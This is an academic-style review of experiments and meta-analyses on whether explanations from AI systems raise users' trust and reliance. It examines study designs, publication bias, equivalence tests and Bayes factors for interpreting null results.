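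In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to decide whether each of 20 mushrooms was edible or hand the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. Participants had practised beforehand with one of two kinds of explanation, and which kind they saw made no significant difference to how often they delegated. They gained 15 points for a correct answer and lost 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

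Participants delegated only 35% of the decisions, although most said at the end that they tended to trust the AI. They were wrong on 45% of the mushrooms they classified themselves, while the AI was wrong on 20% of those they gave it. At those rates, the average result per mushroom would be:

| Penalty for an error | Deciding alone | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +3.8 | +10.1 |
| 25 points | −2.9 | +7.1 |

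The researchers argue that delegation is closer to real trust than a rating is. But people who overestimated their own skill, or who preferred to decide for themselves, would also have kept most of the decisions. The two measures are also on different scales, and no fixed share of delegated decisions corresponds to "I have a tendency to trust the model". A high rating alongside a low delegation rate therefore isn't in itself a contradiction.

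The robot study has a similar problem. Participants had been told to report errors, so they may have slowed down in the game when the robot made one only because they were doing their job. Watching where people look is a somewhat appealing alternative because it doesn't interrupt them. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, stronger than the one between trust and reliance, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. However, that average rests on three correlations from two studies with 41 participants in total.

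### Choosing the main measure in advance

Researchers should choose the main measure that fits the claim they want to make. If they want to know whether an explanation changes people's attitude to a system, they need a questionnaire, and a compliance rate can't replace it. If a shipping company wants fewer near misses, the miss distance matters most, and higher trust without a change in that distance wouldn't meet the company's goal. Compliance is a poor main measure for the company because it also rises when people follow more of the wrong advice.

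Researchers should choose one main measure before they see the results, because testing a second makes a false positive more likely when an explanation has no effect. If both measures matter equally, researchers can require p < .025 for each, but they then need about 21% more participants to keep the same power.

The plan should also settle details that are easy to overlook:

- which statements make up the trust score, and whether distrust counts separately
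- when participants give their ratings, and what happens to people who skip them
- which trials count towards reliance, and whether people make a first choice before they see the advice

The last of these can affect the result itself, as it did in the graduation experiment by Spillner and colleagues. A small pilot study can show whether many participants already give the highest trust rating or follow the aid on nearly every trial.

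A researcher who expects an explanation to affect trust more than behaviour should plan to test that difference directly, by expressing both effects in standard deviations and comparing them in the same people. If the true effects are 0.4 for trust and 0.2 for reliance, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 310 people per group when the two measures correlate at .6, and about 670 when they correlate at .15. None of the experiments that found a gap between ratings and behaviour had close to that many participants.

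## How the null studies compare with studies that found an effect

In four recent experiments, people rated a system as more trustworthy when it provided explanations. The explanations may not account for all of the difference, because in several of the experiments they came with better advice, more practice or a chance to compare two versions.

### Four experiments in which trust rose

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a Python library, using advice from a language model. The advice came in three versions. The first showed only the model's verdict. The second added review comments, about 320 words for each change. The third also highlighted the relevant lines of code, and participants could open a further explanation of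 each. Everyone used each version for three changes and then answered seven questions about trust.

| Version | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Verdict and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Verdict, comments and highlighted explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Trust differed significantly between the versions (F(2,66) = 8.25, p < .001, partial eta squared .20). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the fullest version and the version with only the verdict was significant. That difference was about d = 0.8, twice the average effect in research on explanations.

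Gao and colleagues compared fuller versions of a code review with a bare verdict. This was an unusually stark contrast, because programmers read a review mainly for its comments, and the bare verdict left out most of what they read it for. People may have trusted the fuller versions more because those versions did more of the reviewing. A programming error also made some code changes appear more often in one version than in another, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the difference in trust.

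The AI's verdict always matched the library maintainers' decision, so disagreeing with it was always a mistake by their standard. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations helped people spot bad advice. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fullest explanation led people to scrutinize the advice more, which might reflect better calibrated trust, but the drop in agreement from 89.2% to 77.5% was not significant after correction (p = .063).

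In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker to make a perfect soft-boiled egg. An AI suggested values for settings such as the egg's mass and temperature. Participants cooked three eggs with these suggestions alone, then three more with an explanation as a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. The total trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2 (p < .001), about a quarter of a standard deviation.

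The eggs with explanations always came second, so practice could also have raised the scores. Questionnaire scores rose significantly for familiarity with such systems and for people's general propensity to trust automation, which suggests that practice had an effect. Having just used a system could clearly make someone more familiar with similar ones, but it isn't obvious how an explanation could.

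The explanations also contained better advice than the AI's original suggestions. For an ostrich egg, the AI suggested a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the correct value was 0.7, and the explanation gave a range of 0.6 to 0.7. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, which gave participants a good reason to trust the system more. A control group given the same ranges without reasons would have shown how much the reasons themselves contributed.

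The finding that format "does not matter" is a null result. Trust did not differ significantly between the three formats (p = .26), but with 71 people per format, the study had only about a 22% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two of them.

Many people struggle to read charts that explain a model's predictions, such as a heat map showing where an inspection system found a fault on a circuit board. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a language model describe such charts in plain English. In a preregistered experiment, 128 people saw seven charts both with and without the text. Half saw all seven without the text first, and the other half saw them with the text first.

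After each chart, participants rated one statement about their trust in the model's prediction. The average rating was 3.76 out of 5 without the text and 4.01 with it. The rise of 0.26 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.37 in a statistical model that allows the text's effect to vary from person to person. Ratings of understanding rose by 0.35 points.

Most participants probably didn't read the full text. The description of the circuit-board heat map has more than 200 words, which would take most adults more than half a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including answering the questions, and 16.0 seconds on the page without the text. Trust in that prediction still rose by 0.40 points, the largest increase for any chart that the researchers single out. Some people may have skimmed for the important sentence, but others may have been reassured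 just by seeing an explanation.

The last experiment gives the best evidence that an explanation can raise trust by helping people understand what a machine is doing. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot that led them to a supply drop. The robot followed the planned route across a bridge on a training run, but suddenly turned off the route on the real mission. It did so silently for half of the participants, and told the others that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

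Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 on 11 statements at four points in the mission. The average was 5.1 with the spoken updates and 4.3 without them (F(1,78) = 16.72, p < .001, about d = 0.9). Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups during training, even though the robot that later explained its detour was already giving spoken updates such as "approaching bridge". Immediately after the detour, trust in the silent robot fell while trust in the other held steady, leaving a gap of 1.2 points.

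The explanation helped even when it was wrong. For half of the participants in each group, the riverbed turned out to be full of quicksand and the mission failed. Failure lowered ratings, but Kox and colleagues found no significant evidence that it reduced the explanation's benefit (p = .445). They had expected the explanation to soften the effect of failure, and found no evidence of that either. With about 20 people in each combination of explanation and outcome, the experiment could easily have missed an interaction between the two.

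### What the positive studies have in common

The table compares the four experiments with five that found no significant effect on trust. "Within" means that each person saw every version, and "between" means that each person saw only one.

| Study | Task | Stakes | What the cue added | Design | People | Trust measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust rose* | | | | | | |
| Gao and colleagues | Reviewing code | None | Comments and reasons, to a bare verdict | Within | 34 | 7 items after each version |
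| *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* | Tuning an egg cooker | Game success only | Better settings, to a rough suggestion | Within, fixed order | 213 | Questionnaire after each block |
| Truss and colleagues | Reading charts | None | Plain text, to a difficult chart | Within | 128 | 1 item after each chart |
| Kox and colleagues | Following a robot | Imagined | The reason for a surprising detour | Between | 82 | 11 items, four times per mission |
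| *No significant effect* | | | | | | |
| Ingram and colleagues | Labelling photographs | None | Confidence, to a label people could often check | Within | 74 | Slider after each image |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Choosing police patrols | Points and a bonus | Reasons and confidence, to a recommendation | Between | 180 | Rating after each round |
| Woodcock and colleagues | Watching a diagnosis | None | A sentence, to a long conversation | Between | 750 | 12 questions at the end |
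| Bogani and colleagues (emails) | Spotting fraud | £5 for the best five | Six features, to a label | Between | 363 | 8 items at the end |
| Pharmer and colleagues (Experiment 2) | Steering a ship | Game score | Confidence within a narrow range | Between | 56 | Short rating at the end |

Stakes do not explain why some studies found an effect and others did not. The policing and email experiments offered participants a bonus and found no effect, while the code reviewers had nothing at stake. Sample size does not explain the difference either, since the smallest study found one of the largest effects and the largest study found none.

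A better explanation is how much new information the cue gave people. In three of the positive studies, participants needed something that only the explanation provided: the faults in the code, the right range for a setting or the reason for a detour. The text beside the charts partly fits this pattern, because it put into words what many people could not read from the charts. In the null studies, participants could often check a label themselves, had already watched the chatbot question the patient or saw confidence scores that were always fairly high.

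The policing experiment is an exception, because its explanations contained a lot of information. But participants had already made their own choice based on the investigation notes, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

This explanation is easy to propose after seeing the results, and nine chosen studies aren't enough to test it, especially when the strength of the cue varies along with the task, the questionnaire and the design. A direct test would vary only the strength of the cue. In the robot experiment, for example, researchers could have the robot give equally detailed reasons for an expected turn and an unexpected one, and predict beforehand that only the second would raise trust.

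The disagreement between some of the studies is too large to be chance alone. The rise in the chart experiment was 6.4% of the scale's range. In the first Glasgow experiment, the confidence displays raised trust by 1.4% of the range. A rough calculation gives this difference of five percentage points a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 8.6. The comparison is approximate because the scales and questions differed, but it is more informative than noting that one result was significant and the other was not.

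### Does it help to see both versions?

Three of the four studies that found an effect showed each participant the system both with and without an explanation, while only one of the five null studies did. The greater statistical power of this design may partly explain the difference in results. Participants who see both versions may also notice a difference they would otherwise miss, or guess what the researchers hope to find and rate the system accordingly.

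The chart experiment allows a partial test because Truss and colleagues had planned a separate analysis of the first block of seven charts, when each person had seen only one version. In that block, trust differed between versions by 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.32 (p = .40).

The averages for the second block follow from the published figures, because each overall average combines two blocks of equal size:

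| Block | Trust without text | Trust with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.83 | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| Second | 3.69 | 4.10 | 0.41 |

The difference in ratings between charts with text and bare charts was more than four times as large once people had seen both. People who saw bare charts second rated them lower than people who saw them first, and people who saw charts with text second rated them higher than people who saw them first. This pattern is consistent with a contrast effect.

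Chance could also have produced this result. If the people who started with bare charts happened to be more trusting in general, they would have given higher ratings in both blocks, and the table would look the same. When the analysis allows for such differences between people, the interval for the change from 0.09 to 0.41 is roughly −0.05 to 0.7, which just includes zero. Truss and colleagues also point out that the first-block analysis uses only half the data. If the true effect were 0.26 points, that analysis would have had about a 63% chance of detecting it.

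Ratings of understanding help distinguish between the two possibilities. The text raised them by 0.35 points in the first block and by about the same amount in the second. If participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and tried to please them, they would probably have exaggerated their understanding in the second block too. This is some evidence against guessing as the main cause, although participants may have been less sure how to rate their trust than their understanding, and so more easily influenced.

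Seeing both versions is not enough to raise trust. Everyone in the Glasgow experiments used all the interfaces, and most preferred those with extra information, but trust did not rise significantly. Seeing both versions isn't necessary either, since the robot experiment found an effect even though each participant met only one kind of robot.

How the questions referred to the system may also matter. Gao and colleagues used a questionnaire to have people rate each version as a separate system, immediately after using it. In Glasgow, people knew they were rating the same classifier throughout, and their slider ratings mostly tracked its latest answer. A researcher could test this by repeating the Glasgow experiment with a short questionnaire after each block, and telling half of the participants that each interface belonged to a different classifier.

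Showing people both versions also tests a different practical situation. When a company adds explanations to an existing product, its current users remember the old version and may react as participants did in the second block. New customers will see only the version with explanations, so the first block is a better guide to their response.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

In the meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis, the average correlation is about .19 (roughly d = 0.4), with a 95% confidence interval from .174 to .218. This narrow interval applies to the average across studies and is little help in predicting the effect in any one setting.

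For that, the important number is the between-study variance, an estimate of how much the true correlation differs from study to study after removing chance variation. Atf and Lewis put it at .009. Its square root is the standard deviation of the true correlations, about .095. If these follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within:

0.194 ± 1.96 × 0.095

The resulting range of correlations is about .01 to .38, or from almost zero to about d = 0.8. About one in six true correlations would be below .1, or d = 0.2. The same pooled average is therefore compatible with a null result in one setting and a strong effect in another. A researcher who plans a study for the average effect of d = 0.4 could be working in a setting where the effect is half that size.

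The average may over-represent surveys. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 search results and excluded studies that did not report the statistics they needed, including correlation coefficients and measures of a questionnaire's reliability. Researchers who survey users normally report these, but those who compare two randomly assigned groups often report only means and the result of a statistical test. The average's published precision is consistent with this, since it implies around 35,000 participants in total, or nearly 400 per study, far more than most experiments on explanations recruit.

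In a survey, people might rate both how well a product explains itself and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the product will tend to rate it highly on both, so the two ratings could be correlated even if adding an explanation would not affect trust.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The average correlation appears as both .196 and .194, and its test statistic as both 17.1 and 7.68. The larger statistic fits the published interval, but the smaller one would require a much wider interval, from about .14 to .24. Atf and Lewis also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is hard to see how these produced correlations. These problems would not reduce the average to zero, but they are a reason not to treat .19 as an exact target for new studies.

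Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used stricter rules to study a different question, whether explanations help people make more correct decisions. The analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles and, to avoid carry-over, excludes experiments in which people used several kinds of support. Of the four positive trust studies, only the robot experiment has a design that meets that rule.

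| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Almost all of the benefit seems to come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. An experiment that compares explained advice with no advice at all can therefore make explanations look much more useful than they are. Detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations with 80% power takes more than 1,900 people per group, so we should expect nearly every individual study of whether explanations add to the benefit of advice to produce a null result.

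Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its conduct or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were unclear randomisation, exclusions after random assignment and having no analysis plan written in advance. For the comparison with AI alone, the average effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. The three groups differed significantly (p = .02), and the effect in the low-risk studies was not significant.

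This pattern suggests that flawed methods have inflated some of the apparent benefit. The evidence is limited because only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, and they may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The pattern also did not appear in the comparison with no AI, where the low-risk studies reported the larger average effect (0.62 against 0.37, not a significant difference). These results are for performance, and trust could rise without better decisions, as it may have when people saw text they had little time to read.

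A system's performance generally affects trust more than its statements about itself do. A 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Peter Hancock and colleagues had already found that the robot's performance was one of the strongest influences. In the mission with the detour, success or failure changed the final ratings by 1.6 points, while the explanation changed them by 0.8. Experimenters who vary both the system's performance and its explanations can compare the sizes of the two effects.

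### Null results that nobody can find

A meta-analysis can only include results that researchers can find. If null results are less likely to be written up, or journals are less likely to accept them, its average effect will be too high even when every published study is honest and competent.

Suppose the true effect of explanations is d = 0.2 and many laboratories each test it with 50 people per group. About 17% of the studies will reach significance, with an average effect of about 0.5. The rest will average about 0.14. If every significant study appears in print but only one null study in four does, the published average will be:

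(0.17 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.83 × 0.14) / (0.17 + 0.25 × 0.83) = 0.30

The literature would overstate the effect by half, and adding more studies selected the same way would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Without such bias, large studies should cluster near the average and small ones scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one side of the plot will have fewer points. They judged the plot symmetrical and concluded that publication bias was minimal.

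That conclusion is too confident. Judging symmetry by eye is subjective, and true differences between the studies can disguise a gap or create one. Haag checked for asymmetry formally with Egger's regression test, which assesses whether less precise studies report larger effects, and found no significant sign of bias (p = .52). But this is another null result, and the test would be of little use in the example above, where the studies are all the same size and so differ little in precision.

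A literature search can also miss null results. Atf and Lewis required both "explainability" and "trust" to appear in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. A researcher who measured several outcomes and found no effect on trust might well leave trust out of the abstract. Preregistration helps because a public plan that lists trust as an outcome lets others ask about a missing result.

Missing data causes similar losses after publication. Haag had to exclude eight reports because they did not give a standard deviation and their authors did not answer a request for it. Nobody knows whether those results would have changed the average. Sharing the data would have made the request unnecessary, and can also help researchers correct mistakes. Gao and colleagues published a record of the code changes in each version, so another researcher can check how much the faulty shuffling affected the result.

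### Repeating a study to settle a disagreement

Truss and colleagues first ran their experiment in October 2025, with 63 other people and text from an older language model. Trust rose by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.41), close to the 0.26 in the main study. In the earlier sample, the text almost doubled the median time per page, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, while in the main study it added little more than a second. Trust rose by a similar amount in both, which is another hint that careful reading was not the main cause.

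The agreement between the two experiments makes it unlikely that the increase was due to chance. But both used the same charts and questions, and both showed every participant the two versions. If comparing the versions produced the effect, it would have done so both times. Repeating a study exactly therefore does little to show whether its design caused the result.

A more useful replication would show each person only one version. Judging by the spread of ratings in the first block, detecting a difference of 0.26 points with 80% power would take about 200 people in total. If the true difference is nearer to the 0.1 points observed in that block, detecting it would take about 1,400. The smaller study could reasonably test whether the full 0.26-point effect persists when people have no other version for comparison, but a null result would not rule out an effect of 0.1 points.

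Null results need replication as much as positive ones do, but researchers have less incentive to attempt it. A second study that repeats the first one's weak contrast or insensitive questionnaire will probably fail in the same way. Teams that have reached opposite results could instead design an experiment together. For instance, the Glasgow researchers could supply their photographs and confidence displays, and the code-review team could contribute its method of asking about trust after each version. If they agreed in advance which results would support each explanation, neither team could easily dismiss the outcome.

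## How to tell whether a non-significant result means no effect

In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) reported two p-values of about .2 from the same experiment. They took one as confirmation that explanations did not affect trust and described the other as a clear trend towards an effect.

### What a "trend" can mean

In the experiment, 171 people spent a week using PLANT, a program that picked out the most useful parts of a text before a daily quiz. They believed software made the selections, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. About half could open a short description of how PLANT worked.

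On the fourth day, PLANT recommended the wrong parts of the text to 82 people. Of these, 46 received a notice, with a button for more details, saying that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now fixed. The other 36 received no explanation. Everyone rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each quiz.

| Comparison | People | With explanation | Without | p-value | How the researchers described it |
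|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 171 | 86.2 | 85.0 | .56 | Predicted rise not supported |
| No malfunction, whole week | 89 | 89.2 on day 5 | 85.7 on day 5 | .20 | Explanation "did not affect the trust level" |
| Day after the malfunction | 82 | 84.8 | 79.7 | .19 | "A clear trend" |

The difference of 5.1 points after the malfunction has a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to 12.8, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. Even if explanations did nothing, a difference in the predicted direction would occur half of the time, so calling this result a "trend" overstates the evidence.

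Zafari and colleagues made the opposite mistake with the group that had no malfunction. They predicted that explanations would make no difference while PLANT worked properly, and treated a non-significant test as support. Yet people who received the explanation gave ratings about 3 points higher on each of the three days for which the article reports averages.

The researchers may also have overlooked a significant result. They hypothesized that trust would recover more after the malfunction if people received an explanation. Trust rose from 73.4 to 84.8 in the group with the explanation and from 75.8 to 79.7 in the other, so the recovery was 7.5 points larger with the explanation. The interaction between explanation and time, which tests this difference, was significant (F(1,80) = 5.21, which gives p = .025). The researchers still called the hypothesis unsupported because the groups did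 not differ significantly on day five or on average over the two days, but neither of those comparisons measures recovery.

This is only modest evidence that explanations help. The group that received one started with slightly lower ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise again by chance. The notice also said that the problem was fixed, which could have reassured people even without an explanation of the cause.

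### Deciding what would be too small to matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers who want to argue for "no effect" have to define the smallest effect that would matter in theory or practice. They should choose this smallest effect of interest before they see the data.

Researchers can base the smallest effect that matters on the smallest change users would notice. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which people rated their mood twice, several days apart, and then said whether it had changed. The ratings of those who said "a little" had changed by just under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A trust researcher could likewise have people rate their trust in a system twice, then ask whether they trust it more, less or about the same as before.

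A threshold set for changes in individuals can be too high for changes in a group's average, though. If an explanation raises trust by a full point in one user out of ten and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by only 0.1 points, even though the explanation clearly affected some users.

A company might care more about what people do, and decide that a cue matters only if it changes the compliance rate by at least five percentage points. The second ship-steering experiment could not rule out a change of this size in either direction. It would be better for the company to set separate limits for right and wrong advice.

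The cost of the cue can also set the limit. Suppose an explanation takes five seconds to read and appears in 100,000 cases a year. That is about 139 hours of reading, which costs £5,000 at £36 an hour. If building and maintaining the explanation costs another £15,000 a year and each wrong decision costs £100, the explanation has to prevent 200 errors a year to pay for itself, which means improving accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. To rule out a benefit that small, an experiment would need about half a million decisions per group if people were right 80% of the time. A limit that is well justified in practice can therefore be impossible to test in a laboratory.

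Small effects can matter when people make the same kind of decision many times. *Power to the People* (Bartlett and Charles, 2022) cites an example from baseball in which batting average explained only 0.3% of the variation in success but was still the most important characteristic.

Replications allow another approach, which Uri Simonsohn named "small telescopes". If an astronomer reports a planet and a colleague with a larger telescope can't see it, the planet may still exist, but the first report looks doubtful. Similarly, the replication tests whether the true effect is smaller than one the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For the robot experiment by Kox and colleagues, with about 41 people per group, that threshold is roughly d = 0.34. If the true effect is zero, a replication would need about 100 people per group to have a good chance of ruling out an effect that large.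 This test shows whether the original study could reasonably have detected the effect, but not whether the effect is useful.

Whatever the method, limits are easier to judge in the units of the scale than in standard deviations. Readers can argue about whether a difference of 0.3 points on a five-point trust scale matters, but few have any intuition about 0.4 standard deviations.

### Testing for a negligible effect

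An equivalence test checks whether the data are compatible with an effect large enough to matter, rather than with an effect of zero, as an ordinary test does. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each limit of the range of effects too small to matter. Lakens (2017) is a practical primer on this method.

Suppose a researcher sets limits of d = −0.4 and 0.4, recruits 50 people per group and observes d = 0.1. The standard error is √(2/50), or 0.2. The two tests measure how far the observed effect is from each limit:

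- lower limit: (0.1 + 0.4) / 0.2 = 2.5, which gives p = .006
- upper limit: (0.1 − 0.4) / 0.2 = −1.5, which gives p = .07

The researcher can reject an effect of −0.4 but not one of 0.4. Both tests have to be significant to show that the effect is negligible, so the result is inconclusive, even though the observed effect is much closer to zero than to 0.4.

The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer:

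0.1 ± 1.645 × 0.2 = −0.23 to 0.43

The 90% confidence interval extends past 0.4, so effects that large remain possible. Researchers use a 90% interval for equivalence testing because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail. They don't need to correct for running two tests, because they claim equivalence only if both are significant.

The table shows what happens if larger studies observe the same effect.

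| People per group | 90% interval | Ordinary p-value | Larger p-value of the two equivalence tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.23 to 0.43 | .62 | .07 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | −0.06 to 0.26 | .32 | .001 | Effects as large as 0.4 rejected |
| 1,000 | 0.03 to 0.17 | .03 | below .001 | An effect exists, but it is smaller than 0.4 |

As the studies get larger, the ordinary p-value falls while the evidence that the effect is negligible grows. A reader who treats a high p-value as evidence of no effect would therefore prefer the smallest and least informative study. In the largest study, the effect is statistically significant but still too small to matter by the researcher's own standard.

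The conclusion depends on the limits. With limits of ±0.2 instead of ±0.4, the study with 200 people per group would be inconclusive, because its interval reaches 0.26. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* therefore recommends stating the limits wherever the result appears, including the abstract.

A non-significant result does not rule out an effect just because the study had high power to detect it. Researchers sometimes argue that it does, because the study would probably have found the effect if it existed. But suppose a study has 98 people per group, which gives it 80% power to detect d = 0.4. It could observe d = 0.25, which is not significant (p = .08). The 90% confidence interval would run from 0.02 to 0.48, so an effect of 0.4 would still fit the data well. Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, in *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*,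 note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommended the argument from power in the 1980s, but that statisticians now advise against it.

The PLANT study shows why each null result needs its own interval. On the first day, the effect of offering a description was d = 0.09, with a 90% interval from about −0.16 to 0.34. If effects within ±0.4 count as negligible, this one qualifies, because its whole interval falls within those limits. For the day after the malfunction, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.66, which extends past 0.4, so that result is inconclusive. Zafari and colleagues set no such limits beforehand, so these calculations are only illustrations.

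### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If it is 6 in favour of no effect, the data are six times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at 6/7, or about 86%, while someone who had thought an effect four times as likely as none should put it at 60%.

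Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, used Bayes factors to examine two hypotheses that their ordinary tests had not supported. They showed 157 online participants a simulated conversation in which a university adviser helped them choose courses. The adviser worked alone, called on an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. For about half of the participants, the adviser at first failed to notice an invalid course. The error was always corrected, so every participant got a valid schedule.

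The adviser's errors clearly reduced trust. When the adviser worked alone, for instance, the average rating was 64 out of 100 with an error and 85 without one. The AI's role had no significant effect on any trust measure or on how much an error reduced trust.

Kim and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors for nine questions about trust in the adviser, the AI and the two as a team:

| Possible effect | Bayes factors in favour of leaving it out |
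|---|---|
| Role of the AI | 3.7 to 6.7 |
| Interaction between the AI's role and the adviser's error | 3.6 to 14.5 |

By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3 counts as real evidence, so all of these favour no effect. But they cover only the 109 people who saw an AI, and compare an AI that the adviser called on with one that monitored automatically. They therefore provide no evidence about whether an AI is better than none.

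That omission matters because the researchers had predicted that an error would do less damage with an AI involved than when the adviser worked alone. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the adviser again. An error lowered this rating by 2.0 points when the adviser worked alone, but by only 0.6 points with automatic monitoring. The difference between these drops is 1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.6. This difference is the largest of three possible comparisons, and the overall interaction was not significant, so it doesn't establish that the AI helped. Still, it would be wrong to read the Bayes factors as evidence that the AI offered no protection.

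Every Bayes factor also depends on what the alternative hypothesis predicts. "There is some effect" is too vague to predict anything, so researchers have to specify how likely they consider effects of different sizes. This is the prior. A simple choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, which makes small effects more likely than large ones and effects beyond 2τ improbable. If s is the standard error and z is the observed effect divided by s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

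√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

For the earlier example, with an observed d of 0.1, the results are:

| Prior (τ) | 50 people per group | 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

The data in each column are the same, but the evidence for no effect is weak with the first prior and respectable with the last. A prior with τ = 1 treats effects as large as d = 2 as plausible. That hypothesis predicts an observed effect of 0.1 poorly, so "no effect" easily fits the data better, but only in comparison with an alternative that few trust researchers would believe.

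Kim and colleagues used the default priors of the statistics program JASP. By the simplified formula above, a study with 52 and 57 people in the two AI conditions could produce a Bayes factor of at most 2.3 with τ = 0.4, or 5.3 with τ = 1, even if the average ratings were identical. JASP uses a different distribution and compares several models at once, so these figures don't reproduce its results. But they suggest that the published evidence for no effect would look weaker against an alternative that predicted the modest effects typical of this field.

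Lakens and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. A study found no significant difference between younger and older men in how often they distracted themselves to cope with unpleasant pictures. With a prior based only on the range of the scale, the data favoured no difference by 7.7 to 1. With a prior based on an earlier study, the ratio was only 2.4 to 1, which is inconclusive. Lakens and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of priors that would lead to the same conclusion.

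### Choosing between the two methods

Equivalence tests suit practical decisions. A company that has decided how large a change in reliance would justify adding an explanation can test whether the effect is smaller than that. If the true effect is at least that large, the company will wrongly dismiss it no more than 5% of the time. People who know little about statistics can also understand the result, because they only need to see whether the confidence interval falls within the limits the company set.

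The main objection is that researchers can choose convenient limits. With limits of ±0.8, they can show that two interfaces are equivalent using a small sample. The verdict also changes abruptly at the limit. If the limits are ±0.4, an interval that ends at 0.39 counts as equivalence and one that ends at 0.41 does not. Setting the limits in advance prevents researchers from fitting them to the result, but the limits may still be poorly justified.

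Bayes factors are more useful for comparing theories that make different predictions. If one theory predicts that confidence displays raise trust by about 0.4 standard deviations and another predicts no change, a Bayes factor shows which theory predicted the data better and by how much. It can also show that the data hardly distinguish between them.

Critics of Bayes factors object that reasonable people can choose different priors. A Bayes factor can also misleadingly favor "no effect" when the true effect is small but useful, because zero may predict the data better than a vague alternative does. Lakens and colleagues suggest using both Bayes factors and equivalence tests, because disagreement between them is often informative.

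In the AI-adviser study, participants were slightly more willing to return to an adviser with automatic monitoring than to one who called on the AI. Averaged over errors and correct advice, the difference was about d = 0.09, with a 90% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.41, almost the same as in the example with 50 people per group. This interval includes an effect as large as the average in research on explanations, but a reader who saw only the Bayes factors might conclude that the AI's role made no difference.

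### Reading a null result step by step

Neither method can repair a bad experiment. If nobody read the explanation, a large study will produce a narrow interval around zero, and a Bayes factor will favour no effect. A reader therefore has to check the design as well as the statistics:

1. *Interval.* Find the confidence interval for the difference and compare it with the smallest effect that would matter. If the article gives only the two averages and a t statistic, divide the difference by t to get the standard error. If it gives an F statistic for two groups, the square root of F is t.
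2. *Task.* Ask whether people needed the aid, and whether the cue told them anything they could not already see.
3. *Attention.* Look for evidence that people noticed and understood the cue, such as reading times or a comprehension question.
4. *Interactions.* Check whether the cue had different effects on right and wrong advice, or in conditions that the researchers averaged together.
5. *Cases.* Count the cases and ask how the researchers chose them. One malfunction is a sample of one.
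6. *Measure.* Find out whether anything in the experiment changed the rating or behaviour, and whether there was room for it to rise.

The reader can then draw one of three conclusions about the cue's effect. The *effect is absent or negligible* if the design could have shown an effect and the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. The *effect is possible* if the design could have shown it but the interval includes effects that matter. The *question was not tested* if the design could not have shown the effect, however narrow the interval.

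With illustrative limits of ±0.4, the two studies receive different verdicts for different results:

| Result | Statistical evidence | Main concern about the design | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANT, first day | 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.34 | People had to open the description themselves | Negligible effect of offering it; effect of reading it not tested |
| PLANT, day after the malfunction | 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.66 | One faulty recommendation | Effect possible |
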